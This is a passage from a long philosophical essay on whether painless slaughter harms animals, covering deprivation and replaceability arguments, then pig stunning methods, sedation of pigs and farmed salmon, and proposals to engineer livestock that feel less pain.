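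Most philosophers who disagree hold the deprivation account, on which death harms a creature by taking away the good life it would otherwise have had. If the cow's life has contained 50 units of happiness and the next ten years would have added 100, the injection leaves her with a lifetime total of 50 instead of 150. On this account, that difference is the harm, even if she never feels worse.

Browning and Veit (2020), in *Is Humane Slaughter Possible?*, defend this account for farm animals. They argue that if someone takes away my chance of a pleasure, my life goes less well than it would have, even if I never find out. An Epicurean can reply that in this case I am still alive to have a less pleasant time, but the dead cow is not.

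That reply is consistent but hard to follow in practice. Suppose the cow has an illness that will soon kill her painlessly. An operation would leave her sore for a week and then give her the ten good years. If she loses nothing by dying, the operation only makes her sore, and the vet should never perform it. The philosopher Jeff McMahan makes a similar point about people in *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death*. We think a doctor may cause a patient pain to save her life, even if she can't consent, as long as the life she gets is good enough to outweigh the pain.

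On the deprivation account, death benefits an animal if the life ahead would be worse than nothing. That may be true of many broilers, or of sows in crates too narrow to turn around in. Browning and Veit reply that these animals' prospects are bad only because of where people keep them, and that animals rescued from such farms can live well in sanctuaries. McMahan argues in *Eating meat* that if a miserable future were enough to excuse killing, the Nazis could have called the gassing of concentration camp prisoners euthanasia. He concludes that we should compare death with the life the victim would have if we treated it permissibly.

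These replies show that a farmer can't excuse killing a hen by pointing to misery he is causing, but not that death is a loss to a hen who will in fact spend the rest of her life in the same shed. Death may be the best outcome left for her, and the farmer is to blame for leaving her nothing better.

Another objection is that the cow never wanted the years she lost. The philosopher Christopher Belshaw compares an animal's death to a tractor's lack of oil, which is bad for the tractor but doesn't matter morally. He thinks death matters morally only for a creature that wants to live on, especially one with plans. Browning and Veit answer that nothing matters *to* a tractor, whereas the cow's future pleasures would have mattered to her when she felt them.

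Charlton and Francione go further and argue that every sentient creature wants to stay alive, because sentience evolved to help animals survive. This doesn't follow. Sexual desire evolved because it leads to offspring, but an animal that wants to mate need not want offspring. Their argument from amnesia is better. A person who can't remember or plan anything is still aware of herself from moment to moment, and few people would say that killing her painlessly does her no harm.

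### Weak ties to the future

McMahan accepts that death harms its victim by taking away the good life it would have had, but he doesn't think the harm is simply proportional to how much good life is lost. If it were, the worst time to die would be immediately after beginning to exist. On the common view that we begin to exist at conception, the death of a newly fertilised egg would then be a greater misfortune than the death of a 20-year-old woman.

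He therefore adds a second factor, the strength of the psychological ties between the creature now and the same creature later, when the good things would have happened. These ties include memories, intentions and desires about the future. McMahan calls this the time-relative interest account. He gives no formula, but a simple version would be:

interest in living on = *g*₁*c*₁ + *g*₂*c*₂ + *g*₃*c*₃ + …

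Here *g* is the good in each future year and *c*, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the cow's ties to herself in that year. Suppose each of her ten years is worth 10 units, and *c* is 0.5 for the first year, 0.2 for the next two and 0.1 for the last seven. Her interest in living on is then 5 + 4 + 7 = 16 units instead of 100. McMahan suspects that only much simpler animals have no such ties. He thinks pigs have stronger ties than cows, and cows have stronger ties than chickens.

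The discount doesn't reduce the badness of pain the cow feels now, so a few days of suffering can be worse for an animal than losing years of happiness. In one of McMahan's cases, an animal will soon die painlessly unless we treat it. Treatment would cause a few days of moderate suffering, followed by five years that feel neither good nor bad and then ten very happy years. Because the happiness is so far off, the account can imply that we should let the animal die.

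The account does badly when McMahan reverses the order, so that treatment would bring a few happy days, five neutral years and then a few weeks of intense suffering before death. Because the account also discounts the distant suffering, it can imply that we should save the animal. That seems plainly wrong, and McMahan agrees. To avoid this implication, he adds a principle about bringing animals into existence.

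The philosopher Elizabeth Harman used the case of a horse called Tommy to object. Surgery would make Tommy suffer for two weeks but give him fifteen more healthy years. Without it, he would have five comfortable years and then several months of horrible suffering before dying. Harman thought McMahan's view implied that Tommy shouldn't have the surgery, since he has only weak ties to himself in five years' time. McMahan replies that Tommy will be alive in five years with or without the surgery, and that he will then have a strong interest in not suffering, which we should take into account now. So a farmer can't use the discount to justify neglecting an illness that will hurt an animal later.

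### Lives without a story

The philosopher David Velleman argued in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) that the value of a life is not simply the sum of its good moments. Suppose two people have equal amounts of happiness and misery, but one life goes from misery to contentment and the other from contentment to misery. Most people would choose the first. Velleman explains this by arguing that later events can change the meaning of earlier ones. For example, if someone learns from a bad ten-year marriage how to make a good one, those years were not just wasted.

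Velleman argues that a cow can't think of herself as living through a series of events, so she can't care which series she gets. He concludes that she has good and bad moments, but that they don't add up to anything good or bad for her, so she loses nothing by dying early.

If a cow's good and bad moments never add up to anything for her, it is difficult to explain why a vet should hurt her briefly today to spare her months of lameness. Most people think the vet would be doing it for her sake. If her bad moments can add up, it is hard to see why her good ones can't. Babies can't care about the story of their lives either, yet most people think a baby who dies has lost something.

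Browning and Veit also think the shape of a life matters, but they draw the opposite conclusion about animals. In their view, being worse off than before is bad in itself, in addition to whatever is bad about the event that caused it. Slaughter usually involves some fear or pain, and because it comes at the end of life, no later pleasure can make up for it. They apply this view even to animals that can't remember better times or anticipate what will happen to them.

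That is harder to accept, because the preference for lives that improve comes from thinking about people, who look back on their lives. Many natural deaths also involve suffering, so bad endings aren't unique to slaughter. A cow who dies in her sleep has no bad ending, so if her death harms her, it does so only by depriving her of the life she would have had.

The RSPCA, a British animal charity, calls slaughter humane if the animal doesn't feel pain, suffering or distress. Browning and Veit set a stricter standard, under which a humane practice must do the animal little or no harm of any kind, including the loss of future pleasure. Their main conclusion is therefore that slaughter can never be fully humane. They allow that someone who thinks preventing suffering matters more than providing pleasure might still find slaughter acceptable, and they support every effort to make it less bad,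 such as giving animals pleasant sounds, smells and activities beforehand.

### A hundred meals from one pig

McMahan uses the term "humane omnivorism" for eating meat only from animals that farmers have raised without suffering and killed with as little pain and fear as possible. In *Eating meat*, he judges it by two requirements usually discussed in connection with war and self-defence. Necessity requires us to choose the least harmful way of getting what we want, even if it is slightly less convenient. Proportionality requires that the harm not be excessive in relation to the benefit.

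McMahan thinks meat usually fails the requirement of necessity, because people can get comparable pleasure and nutrition from plants. Someone who does enjoy meat more gains only the difference in pleasure between a meal with meat and one without. McMahan estimates that a pig provides about 100 meals. On a factory farm, it lives in misery for 6 to 12 months, or roughly two to four days per meal. He thinks this suffering is clearly disproportionate to the diner's extra pleasure, even if a pig's suffering matters less than ours.

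Suppose a pig has lived contentedly for a year and reached full size, so keeping it longer would cost the farmer money. McMahan assumes it would naturally live another five years. Killing it now would give 100 people a slightly better meal each, which adds up to well under 100 hours of extra pleasure. The pig would lose five years of eating, lying in the sun and being with other pigs. McMahan adds that pigs concentrate on their food, while people often talk or look at a screen as they eat.

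Five years is about 1,826 days, so the pig would need just over three minutes of equally intense pleasure a day to match the diners' 100 hours. If its pleasure counted for a tenth as much as ours, it would need about 33 minutes. In his other chapter, McMahan puts a pig's natural lifespan at about fifteen years, which would make the loss much greater.

The calculation adds up the pleasure of 100 diners. Taurek would instead compare the pig's loss with one person's slightly better dinner, so the case against killing the pig is stronger if we don't add pleasure across individuals.

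McMahan's other chapter gives an example about people who reject factory farming but accept humane omnivorism. In it, an animal provides 20 meals, each of which gives someone 10 more units of pleasure than a meal without meat. We may cause a person at most a tiny amount of suffering to give 20 others that benefit. If an animal's suffering counts for a tenth as much as a person's, we may cause the animal at most ten times that amount, which is still small. Yet humane omnivores think we may take many years of good life from the animal for the same meals. They must therefore think that a small amount of suffering is worse for an animal than losing a much larger amount of happiness.

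Animals' weak ties to their future give this belief some support, but McMahan doubts that they give it enough. Even a cow or a pig has fairly strong ties to itself over the next few weeks, and the pleasure it would get just from eating for another month might outweigh the diners' extra pleasure. He is less sure of this than of the claim that a full five years would outweigh it.

A farmer could object that nobody was going to feed the pig for another five years. If he couldn't sell the meat, he wouldn't have bred the pig, and it wouldn't have had the good year either.

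### The pig's interest in bacon

The essayist Leslie Stephen made much the same argument in 1896, writing that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon", and that if all the world were Jewish there would be no pigs.

Henry Salt, an animal rights campaigner, answered him that December in *The Philosopher and the Pig*. He imagined the pig replying that nobody had consulted it about coming into the world, and that it had never agreed to be butchered in return for its life. In *A Metaphysic of the Larder* (1923), Salt argued that we can call an existing pig happy or unhappy, but not a pig that never exists, so we can't claim to have improved a pig's position by breeding it. He noted that fox-hunters and people who bred guinea pigs for experiments used Stephen's argument too. He also wrote a comic poem, *The Cry of the Might Have Been*, in which unborn pigs complain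 that vegetarians have robbed them of their birthright of muck, garbage and the knife.

Salt was right that giving a creature life doesn't give anyone the right to take it away. Parents don't have that right over their children. McMahan imagines creating human beings whose minds would never develop beyond an animal's, giving them contented lives and then painlessly killing them for their organs. Most people would think this wrong, even though these human beings would owe their lives to the practice and each death would save several people, a far greater benefit than a more enjoyable meal.

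Salt's claim about non-existence is less secure. If we can't compare existing with never existing, then a pig that spends its whole life in agony is no worse off than if nobody had bred it. One can answer that such a life is *bad* for the pig without being worse for it than never existing. But then a happy life can be good for a pig in the same sense, which restores part of Stephen's argument.

*The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry* distinguishes two ways of understanding the claim that a good life makes up for an early death. The first, which Salt attacked, is that a pig is better off with a short, happy life than with none. The second is that the pig's death is a loss to the pig, but the next pig's happiness makes up for it in the world as a whole. On this second view, keeping one happy pig in a stall for ten years does as much good as keeping ten happy pigs there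 one after another for a year each.

### Singer's changes of mind

Singer has defended versions of replaceability since 1979. In the first edition of *Practical Ethics*, he argued that it can be permissible to kill an animal painlessly if it is not self-aware and another with an equally good life takes its place. By 1985 he had accepted that the same must be true of humans at a similar mental level, including newborn babies, a view that made him notorious.

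In *Taking Life* (2011), an extract from the third edition of *Practical Ethics*, Singer argues that a self-aware person who wants to finish her studies or have children loses something by dying that the birth of someone else can't replace. An animal that doesn't think of itself as existing over time has no such desires. If someone kills it in its sleep and a new animal comes into existence, Singer argues, this is no different, as far as its own awareness goes, from falling asleep and waking up, because it would not have remembered existing before even if it had woken.

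He thought this was a weak defence of meat. It doesn't apply to factory farms, where the animals' lives seem to be a burden to them. If creating happy lives is good in itself, we should perhaps replace most people with a much larger number of happy mice. And if creating happy people is better than creating happy mice, we should mostly grow plants, because in most places that lets the land feed more people.

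The philosopher Lori Gruen, commenting on the extract, doubted that farm animals live so completely in the present. She gave the example of a cow crossing a field to reach better grass. If someone painlessly kills the cow on the way, her desire to get there goes unsatisfied, even if she has no idea of death. In replies published by the National Humanities Center in 2011, Singer agreed that awareness of the future is a matter of degree. He said that painlessly killing such a cow would be wrong, though less seriously so than killing a creature with a clearer and longer view of its future. He also cited studies of scrub jays that seem to show birds anticipating the future. In 2020, however, Browning and Veit found little or no evidence that animals have preferences about their own continued lives.

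The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had made much the same objection as Korsgaard, that a replacement would have preferences to satisfy too. Singer was then a preference utilitarian, meaning he thought we should satisfy preferences as far as possible. He answered that creating a preference is like entering a debit in a ledger, and that satisfying it only cancels the debit. Like Fehige, he used thirst as an example, saying that we don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water.

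Like Fehige's view, this answer implies that every life ends in debit, because every life leaves some desires unsatisfied. To avoid the conclusion that it would have been better if none of us had been born, Singer added that some things, such as happiness, are good whether or not anyone already wants them.

McMahan argues in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* (2025) that this combination can't work. If the happiness in a new life can outweigh the desires that will go unsatisfied in it, enough happiness in new lives can also outweigh one person's desire to go on living, so people are replaceable. If no amount of happiness can outweigh an unsatisfied desire, nobody should have children. In his foreword to the issue of *Ethics & Bioethics* where this paper appeared, Singer says that McMahan "ably indicates" the difficulties of his own 2011 position. Singer had since become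 a hedonistic utilitarian. If a hedonistic utilitarian also accepts the total view, people are replaceable in principle, although fear and grief would nearly always make replacing them wrong.

### Two women and two stalls

Singer also supports replaceability with an example from Parfit. A pregnant woman could take a harmless pill to cure a defect in the fetus. A second woman could avoid the same defect by waiting three months before she conceives. Neither bothers, and both children have lives worth living. The first child can complain that her mother should have taken the pill, but the second can't complain in the same way, because if her mother had waited, a different child would have been born. Yet the two women seem to have acted equally wrongly. Singer concludes that we must give some weight to the lives of those who would exist if we chose differently.

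McMahan accepts this but denies that it supports replacing anyone. Both women will have one child whatever they do, whereas killing an animal and breeding another means that two animals live instead of one. He compares saving a woman of 20, who would then live to 80, with creating a new person who would live to 60. Either choice produces 60 more years of good life, but hardly anyone thinks we have as strong a reason to create the new person as to save the woman.

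In *Killing Happy Animals* (2013), Tatjana Višak rejects replaceability for people and animals alike. She defends a form of utilitarianism on which we should do what is best for the individuals who already exist or will exist regardless of what we choose. Singer calls this the "prior existence" view. On this view, coming into existence doesn't make a cow better off than she would otherwise have been, because she wouldn't have existed. The new cow's happiness therefore can't make up for what the killed cow loses.

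McMahan takes a position between Višak's and Singer's. He thinks there is some reason to create a happy animal, but a stronger reason to give the same happiness to one that already has an interest in it. Suppose the sleeping cow's interest in living on is 16 units, and a new cow's happiness counts for a tenth of its full value. A new cow with ten good years worth 100 units would then contribute only 10 units, so it would take two new cows to outweigh the sleeping cow's interest. McMahan also believes in constraints against killing, which are strong for people and weaker for creatures with simpler minds. He thinks that without these constraints, the happiness of enough new people could outweigh an existing person's life.

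### Whether to breed happy animals

Most people think it would be wrong to have a child who was certain to be miserable, but they don't think anyone has a duty to have a child merely because it would be happy. The philosopher Jan Narveson discussed this in 1967, and McMahan later named it "the Asymmetry". Narveson argued that a miserable child will exist and have a complaint, but if nobody conceives the happy child, it will never exist to complain. Timothy Sprigge replied that if a miserable child has reason to complain, a happy child has reason to be grateful.

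Suppose a farmer could breed ten happy cows, each with 50 units of happiness and 5 of suffering in her life, or ten miserable cows with the figures reversed. Leaving aside the effects on everyone else, the value of each herd compared with an empty field is:

| View | Happy herd | Miserable herd |
|---|---|---|
| Strict suffering-minimiser | −50 | −500 |
| Total view | 500 − 50 = 450 | 50 − 500 = −450 |
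| Only existing creatures count | 0 | 0 |

The suffering-minimiser would breed neither herd, because even happy cows suffer a little. On the total view, the farmer has a reason to breed the happy herd and a reason not to breed the miserable one. On the prior existence view, which counts only existing creatures, he has no reason on the cows' behalf to do either. That seems right for the happy herd but terrible for the miserable one, and Singer and McMahan both reject the view for this reason. Its defenders could say that once the miserable cows are born, the farmer will have a duty to relieve their suffering, and that he shouldn't take on a duty he knows he can't fulfil. But the reason not to breed them seems to be their suffering rather than the farmer's duty.

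The Asymmetry fits the common reaction to both herds, but its defenders have to explain why the happy cows' suffering isn't a decisive reason against breeding them. According to McMahan, happiness may give us no reason to create a life yet still make up for suffering within it, in which case it has "offsetting weight" but no "reason-giving weight". If so, the farmer may breed the happy herd but doesn't have to. Some philosophers, including McMahan, prefer a weaker asymmetry, on which a life's happiness gives us some reason to create it, but less than an equally bad life gives us not to.

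McMahan also uses the Asymmetry to repair his account of death. He argues that an animal with no ties to its future is in much the same position as an animal that doesn't exist yet. Nobody has to keep it alive for its own sake if its future would be good, but there is a strong reason not to keep it alive if its future would be bad. That reason doesn't depend on the animal's ties to its future, so it applies to other animals too. We should therefore not save the animal that would have a few happy days now and weeks of intense suffering in five years.

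A suffering-minimiser and a defender of the total view could both accept the killing of the sleeping cow, but they would disagree about whether the farmer should replace her. The suffering-minimiser would want him to leave her stall empty. The defender of the total view would want him to fill it with another happy cow, to make up for the ten good years of life lost. Višak would say that he shouldn't have killed the first cow, and that replacing her doesn't put that right.

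| Account | Does dying in her sleep harm the contented cow? | Does an equally happy new cow make up for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bentham and Epicurus | No | There is no harm to make up for |
| Strict suffering-minimiser | No, and it may spare her some pain | No, the new cow only adds suffering |
| Deprivation account | Yes, by as much as her lost years would have been good | Not for her |
| McMahan | Yes, but less than it would harm a person who lost equally good years | Partly, and perhaps fully if her interest in living on is weak enough |
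| Velleman | No, because her moments don't add up to a good life for her | There is no harm to make up for |
| Browning and Veit | Yes, through lost pleasure, though without the further harm of a bad ending | Not for her |
| Singer in 2011 | Only so far as she has desires about her future | Yes if she has no such desires, otherwise not fully |
| Total view | Yes, if she would have had more happiness than suffering | Yes, if the new cow exists only because she died |
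| Višak | Yes, she loses the good years she would have had | No |

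## Slaughter under sedation, and animals made unable to suffer

A cow who dies in her sleep is spared the lorry and the slaughterhouse, but most pigs go through both and can suffer in many ways before they are stunned. Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues (2020) list twelve kinds of harm that a pig may experience in *Welfare of pigs at slaughter*, a report for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU. The harms are heat stress, cold stress, fatigue, prolonged thirst, prolonged hunger, impeded movement, restricted movement, trouble resting, aggression from other pigs, pain, fear and respiratory distress. The report identifies 30 hazards that cause these harms and traces 29 of them at least partly to staff who lacked skills or were tired.

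### The last day of a pig's life

Farmers stop feeding pigs before the journey to slaughter so that the pigs don't vomit or overheat on the lorry, and so that their gut contents don't contaminate the meat. A survey of 739 journeys to 37 slaughterhouses in five European countries found that the risk of death doubled when farmers had not fasted the pigs before loading. But fasting pigs for too long can make them harder to load. Pigs that had gone 18 hours without food backed away, turned round and squealed more than pigs that had eaten.

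Loading splits up familiar groups, and pigs often fight when they meet strangers. On the lorry they may be hot, crowded or thirsty, and they may wait on board for five minutes to four hours after it arrives. They then usually go into holding pens, where mixing groups can start fights that last for hours. Nielsen and colleagues think slaughterhouses should avoid keeping pigs in these pens unless the wait is good for them.

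Restraint and stunning come next. Some slaughterhouses lower groups of pigs into gas, while others pass an electric current through each pig's brain. In automated electrical systems, pigs have to walk in single file, which many are reluctant to do. The Animal Welfare Committee's *Opinion on the welfare impacts on pigs of high concentration CO2 gas* (2025), written for the UK's governments, describes a slaughterhouse that had redesigned its system to make this less stressful. Even there, about half the pigs needed a brush on their backs to keep them moving, and staff used an electric prod on about 4%.

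Finally, a worker cuts the pig's main blood vessels and it bleeds to death. If the current passed only through its head, it can regain consciousness within 25 to 30 seconds unless the worker cuts promptly. A current that also passes through the chest stops the heart, and the pig doesn't wake.

### Carbon dioxide

UK slaughterhouses use carbon dioxide (CO2) to stun around 90% of their pigs, or about 10 million a year, according to the Humane Slaughter Association's *HSA welcomes UK Government consultation on ban to end CO₂ stunning* (2026). *Lifting the veil of 'humane slaughter' to reveal the hidden suffering* (Stevenson, 2026) gives about 67% for the EU. A moving gate usually pushes five to seven pigs into a metal cage, which a machine lowers into a pit of gas.

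The gas hurts because it dissolves in the moist lining of the eyes, nose, mouth and lungs and forms carbonic acid. The Animal Welfare Committee thinks this becomes painful at a concentration of around 40 to 50%, and slaughterhouses use 80% or more. CO2 also causes "air hunger", the urge to breathe that builds during a long breath-hold. People feel it intensely when breathing air with as little as 7% CO2, and pigs' breathing works in much the same way. Breathing deeply usually brings some relief, but in the pit it only draws in more gas. The pigs gasp, squeal and try to escape. In published studies they took between 21 and 60 seconds to lose consciousness.

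Better training can't prevent this harm. The *Letter to EC on Article 13 TFEU* (2026), which criticises the European Commission, quotes EFSA's finding that there is no way to prevent or correct it because it is "inherent to the stunning method".

Slaughterhouses can lower groups of pigs into argon instead of CO2. Either gas lets pigs stay in their groups, which spares them the stress of single file. This is the usual defence of CO2, and it was reasonable when the only practical alternative was electricity. Argon is heavier than air and makes pigs unconscious by depriving them of oxygen. Pigs can't sense it and show almost no escape behaviour in it. They take 22 to 77 seconds to lose consciousness, slightly longer than in CO2, and must stay in the gas longer to make sure they die. In one trial, none needed a second stun after 250 seconds.

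Argon costs more, and the longer wait slows the line. The Animal Welfare Committee describes its ethics as mainly utilitarian and accepts that people may use animals for important benefits. It still concludes that neither speed nor lower cost can justify a painful method.

Electrical stunning has an advantage over any gas, since it should make a pig unconscious within a tenth of a second. But if the current is too weak, the pig may be paralysed while still awake. The committee thinks electricity could be better than gas if slaughterhouses can get the handling right.

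### What the law allows

EU law includes CO2 among the permitted ways to stun pigs, and the UK kept that list when it left the EU. Great Britain requires pigs to stay in the gas until they are dead, while the EU also allows them to come out unconscious if they are then killed quickly.

The UK government's advisers called in 2003 for carbon dioxide stunning of pigs to be phased out within five years. Their successors on the Animal Welfare Committee recommended a ban in October 2025, also within five years. Defra's *Consultation on Carbon Dioxide Stunning of Pigs*, which opened on 26 October 2026 and closes on 21 December, proposes a ban across the UK. The Humane Slaughter Association says the government is considering a transition of two or three years. The government expects the change to add about 87p to the cost of slaughtering each pig, or roughly a tenth of a penny per sausage.

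In the EU, by contrast, The Brussels Times' *Animal Welfare Commissioner* reported in June 2026 that Olivér Várhelyi, the animal welfare commissioner, had told campaigners that the Commission did not intend to ban or phase out CO2 stunning. FarmingUK's *EU rules out CO2 pig stunning ban as UK weighs phase-out* (2026) gives his reason, which was that slaughterhouses may already use the alternatives. Stevenson replies that they are unlikely to switch while the law still allows CO2. The past twenty years support him, since UK slaughterhouses were also free to use argon and most chose CO2.

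The Commission added methods to the permitted list in 2026. pigua.info's *EU authorises new stunning and killing methods for pigs* describes a bolt gun that stuns piglets without piercing the skull, and a nitrogen-filled foam for pigs weighing 15 to 41 kg. But the Commission approved the foam only for killing pigs outside normal slaughter, and most pigs in normal slaughter are too heavy for it anyway.

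### What a tranquilliser would remove

Suppose someone sedated the pigs before they left the farm. The best-known drug for this is azaperone, sold as Stresnil. At ordinary doses it calms pigs by blocking receptors for adrenaline and related chemicals. It takes effect within about half an hour of injection and lasts four to eight hours.

Mestorino, Marchetti and colleagues (2013) explain in *Depleción tisular de azaperona y su metabolito azaperol tras administración oral* that tranquillisers for pigs became common in the 1970s. Stress during handling and transport was killing many pigs and making the meat of others pale, soft and watery. Boars that travelled together also fought, which damaged their carcasses. The first drugs, such as chlorpromazine, are now illegal to use in food animals.

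The table shows what azaperone might do at each stage.

| Stage | Main harms | Likely effect of azaperone |
|---|---|---|
| Loading and transport | Fear, fights, hunger, thirst, heat, cold | Less fear and fighting, no help with hunger or thirst, perhaps more trouble with cold |
| Holding pens | Fights, thirst, trouble resting | Less fighting and easier rest |
| Single file and restraint | Fear, isolation, pain from prods | Less fear, but drowsy pigs may be harder to move |
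| CO2 | Acid pain, air hunger, fear | Perhaps less fear, but probably as much pain and air hunger |
| Electrical stunning, if it works | Almost none once the current starts | Little or none |
| Bleeding | Pain and fear if the pig wakes | Perhaps less fear |

The entry about cold is based on tests in which pigs' body temperature fell at azaperone doses of 2 mg per kilogram or more. *Azaperone Summary Report (2)* (1997), from the EMEA (now the European Medicines Agency), also reports a fall in blood pressure at every dose.

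Azaperone is a sedative, not a painkiller, so it wouldn't stop the acid from hurting. It might even hide the pain, because a drowsy pig may struggle less. At high doses it can cause catalepsy, in which an animal stays still without being asleep. Sedating pigs before CO2 could therefore make the pit look much better to an inspector while doing little to reduce the pigs' suffering.

There is also little human testimony about how azaperone feels. In one old study, psychiatric patients became drowsy and some complained of dizziness at the highest dose, but EMEA found the study poorly controlled. Some experiments on pigs suggest that azaperone reduces anxiety. It is most promising for the journey, the holding pens and the walk to an electrical stunner, where fear and fighting are a large part of the problem.

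### Residues in the meat

Azaperone leaves most of a pig's body quickly, but a lot of it stays where the needle went in. In the main study that EMEA considered, researchers injected pigs with 2 mg per kilogram and killed four of them at each of several times afterwards. Within a day, average residues in ordinary muscle, fat, skin, liver and kidney were below the legal limit of 100 micrograms per kilogram. At the injection site, the range was:

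| Days after injection | Azaperone at the injection site (micrograms per kg) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,960 to 51,900 |
| 3 | 164 to 11,100 |
| 5 | 4,230 to 29,600 |
| 7 | Below 25 to 155 |

Even after five days, the lowest figure was more than 40 times the limit. EMEA concluded that these residues rule out giving the drug on the way to slaughter. EMEA's companion *Azaperone Summary Report (1)* (1998) left open the possibility of ensuring that nobody ate the injection site. A slaughterhouse would then have to find that site and cut it out of every pig.

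European countries then set different withdrawal periods, from 7 to 18 days. In September 2019 the German authorities asked for a review because they doubted that the shorter periods protected consumers. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions and answers on the review of withdrawal periods for Stresnil* (2020) gives the outcome as 18 days everywhere, with no more than 5 ml of the drug at any one injection site. That volume contains 200 mg, or 2 mg per kilogram for a 100 kg pig. The pig would be fully awake again more than two weeks before anyone could lawfully slaughter it for food.

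Giving the drug by mouth would avoid the injection site. Mestorino and colleagues gave 13 young pigs a single oral dose of 4 mg per kilogram, then killed five after 6 hours, four after 24 and four after 48. Residues were below the limit in every tissue they tested at all three times. They calculated a withdrawal period of zero but suggested 6 hours as a precaution.

The result is encouraging for consumers, but the researchers measured only residues. They didn't transport the pigs or test whether the drug made them less afraid. The pigs weighed 30 to 45 kg, less than half the typical slaughter weight, and each received its dose through a tube in the mouth, which would be slow for a whole lorryload. If the effects last between four and eight hours, a pig slaughtered six hours after its dose could be sedated for the journey but no longer sedated when it reaches the stunner.

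### Salmon and clove oil

Fish farmers have an easier drug to work with. They add isoeugenol, a chemical related to clove oil, to the water, and fish absorb it through their gills. Norway approved a version called AQUI-S for salmon and rainbow trout in 2013. The *AQUI-S 540 mg/mL concentrate for treatment solution* entry in the EU's medicines database lists a withdrawal period of two degree-days. A degree-day is one day in water at 1 °C, so the wait in days is two divided by the water temperature. That is twelve hours at 4 °C, six at 8 °C and a little over three at 15 °C.

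A six-hour wait is far more practical than an 18-day one, but it still prevents a farmer from keeping fish sedated until they die. The drug's *Summary of Product Characteristics* covers handling, transport and vaccination, and doesn't mention slaughter. It says to put the fish in fresh water to recover. A farmer could sedate salmon for a stressful move in the morning and kill them that afternoon, when they could feel fear again.

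New Zealand has allowed fish to be sedated at harvest. Nicki Holmyard, writing for the Global Seafood Alliance in about 2017, reported that the country's largest salmon company had used the sedative AQUI-S at harvest while exporting to the United States for more than 20 years. The US Food and Drug Administration then turned away several shipments that contained isoeugenol, and the company switched to pumps that move unsedated fish quickly to the stunner. Holmyard also noted that the use of such drugs at harvest was limited in the EU.

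The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Study Protocol for a Compassionate Aquaculture Investigational New Animal Drug (INAD) Exemption* (2023) lists only one approved fish anaesthetic, tricaine, which has a 21-day withdrawal period. The protocol lets registered facilities use a related clove-oil drug, eugenol, in a trial due to run until the end of 2027. Eugenol is therefore still experimental in the United States and not generally available to salmon farms for use at harvest.

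A sedated fish may also not be calm. According to the summary for AQUI-S, nobody fully understands how isoeugenol works, but it blocks signals from nerves to muscles in rats. If it mainly does the same in fish, a motionless salmon might still be frightened. The same doubt applies to chilling, which one Scottish producer told Holmyard calmed its salmon. Measuring brain activity, or testing whether fish avoid the treated water, would give better evidence than stillness does.

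Sedation also matters less if a farm can stun fish quickly. Another Scottish producer said that its salmon became unconscious six to eight seconds after entering the harvest pen. The UK government has told Parliament that it will introduce humane slaughter requirements for farmed fish, which could make fast stunning more common.

### Four verdicts on sedated slaughter

Suppose a drug removed a pig's fear, left no harmful residue and was given before an effective stun. On Nagel's view, everyone would have a reason to want pigs to have it. Slaughterhouse operators would have more to do than shoppers, but an extra tenth of a penny on a sausage is a very small price for shoppers to pay to spare a pig half a minute of pain. Nagel would still ask what pleasures the pig loses by dying.

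A person who wants only to minimise suffering would welcome the drug even more warmly, and would have no remaining objection to the slaughter itself. But she should ask whether it was the best use of her effort. Thirty seconds of distress for each of 10 million pigs comes to about 83,000 hours a year. A reform that spared each hen 275 hours of disabling pain over her life, as moving from a cage to an aviary seems to, would prevent as many hours of suffering in a flock of about 300. This compares only duration, and a few seconds of choking on acid may be much worse than an hour with a broken keel. Someone who accepts a lexical threshold might deal with the pit first if nothing else pushes pigs past that threshold.

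The rational egoist would sedate pigs only if it paid him. The history of these drugs suggests that it sometimes does, because sedated boars fight less and calmer pigs make better pork. He has no reason to care whether azaperone removes a pig's fear or just the behaviour that spoils the meat, though subjectivists who care about pigs have a reason to find out. Carruthers's view is that the pig has no direct claim to the drug.

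Korsgaard can agree that, if a pig is going to die today, being calm is better for it than being terrified. She would deny that this makes the slaughter acceptable, because the pig still loses its life and the sedative only stops it from minding what happens beforehand. Her objection depends on death harming the pig, so readers who doubt that a painless death does so will find it less persuasive.

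### Wirehead your chickens

If it is good to stop an animal minding the last day of its life, it might seem better still to stop it minding all the others. *Wirehead your Chickens*, a 2018 essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests doing this by numbing farm animals with drugs, removing the part of the brain responsible for suffering, breeding chickens with smaller brains, or amputating body parts that would otherwise cause pain. "Wireheading" means producing pleasure or contentment by acting directly on the brain. The essay argues that people reject these ideas because they ask what they would want in the chicken's place, and so try to reduce a "human proxy" for suffering rather than the chicken's actual suffering.

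The essay has a point that imagination can mislead people about what hens feel. They may find a bare shed depressing when the hens in it don't, and miss leg pain they can't see. But the commenter ozymandias replied that most critics aren't making this mistake, because they care about more than suffering, for chickens as well as for people. A smaller brain may mean less pleasure, and a hen without legs can't do many of the things hens enjoy. The author conceded that people may have such values, and asked only that they stop saying suffering is all they care about.

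It is fair to ask that of a strict suffering-minimiser. On the formula −*S*, a shed of chickens that can't suffer scores 0, the same as an empty shed, so she can't object to it. On the total view, such chickens would be a great improvement if they could still feel pleasure, but if they felt nothing, they would be no better than no chickens at all.

Another commenter suggested that most people judge a change to someone's mind by whether that individual would have wanted it beforehand. This test is quite helpful for changes to living chickens. The lame broilers who ate more of the feed with carprofen gave some sign of wanting a painkiller, but no hen has shown any sign of wanting to lose her legs. The test can't be applied to breeding, because a chicken bred to feel less pain is a different chicken from the one the farmer would otherwise have had, and it didn't exist beforehand to want the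 change.

Painkillers are the least speculative idea in the essay. One commenter recalled an analysis that put the cost of giving livestock opioids at pennies per pound of meat, but couldn't find it again. Even if the figure is right, a drug that works until slaughter will usually still be in the animal when it dies. Opioids, like other drugs, would need a withdrawal period before slaughter, during which the animals would have no pain relief.

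### Blind hens and livestock that feel less pain

The philosopher Paul Thompson's *The Opposite of Human Enhancement* (2008) discusses hens that are blind from birth because of a genetic mutation. There is evidence that they cope better with crowding than sighted hens do. If a farmer is going to crowd his hens anyway, it seems kinder to use blind ones. Most people find the idea repugnant. Thompson thought the arguments for changing animals in such ways were easier to state than the arguments against, which relied heavily on intuition.

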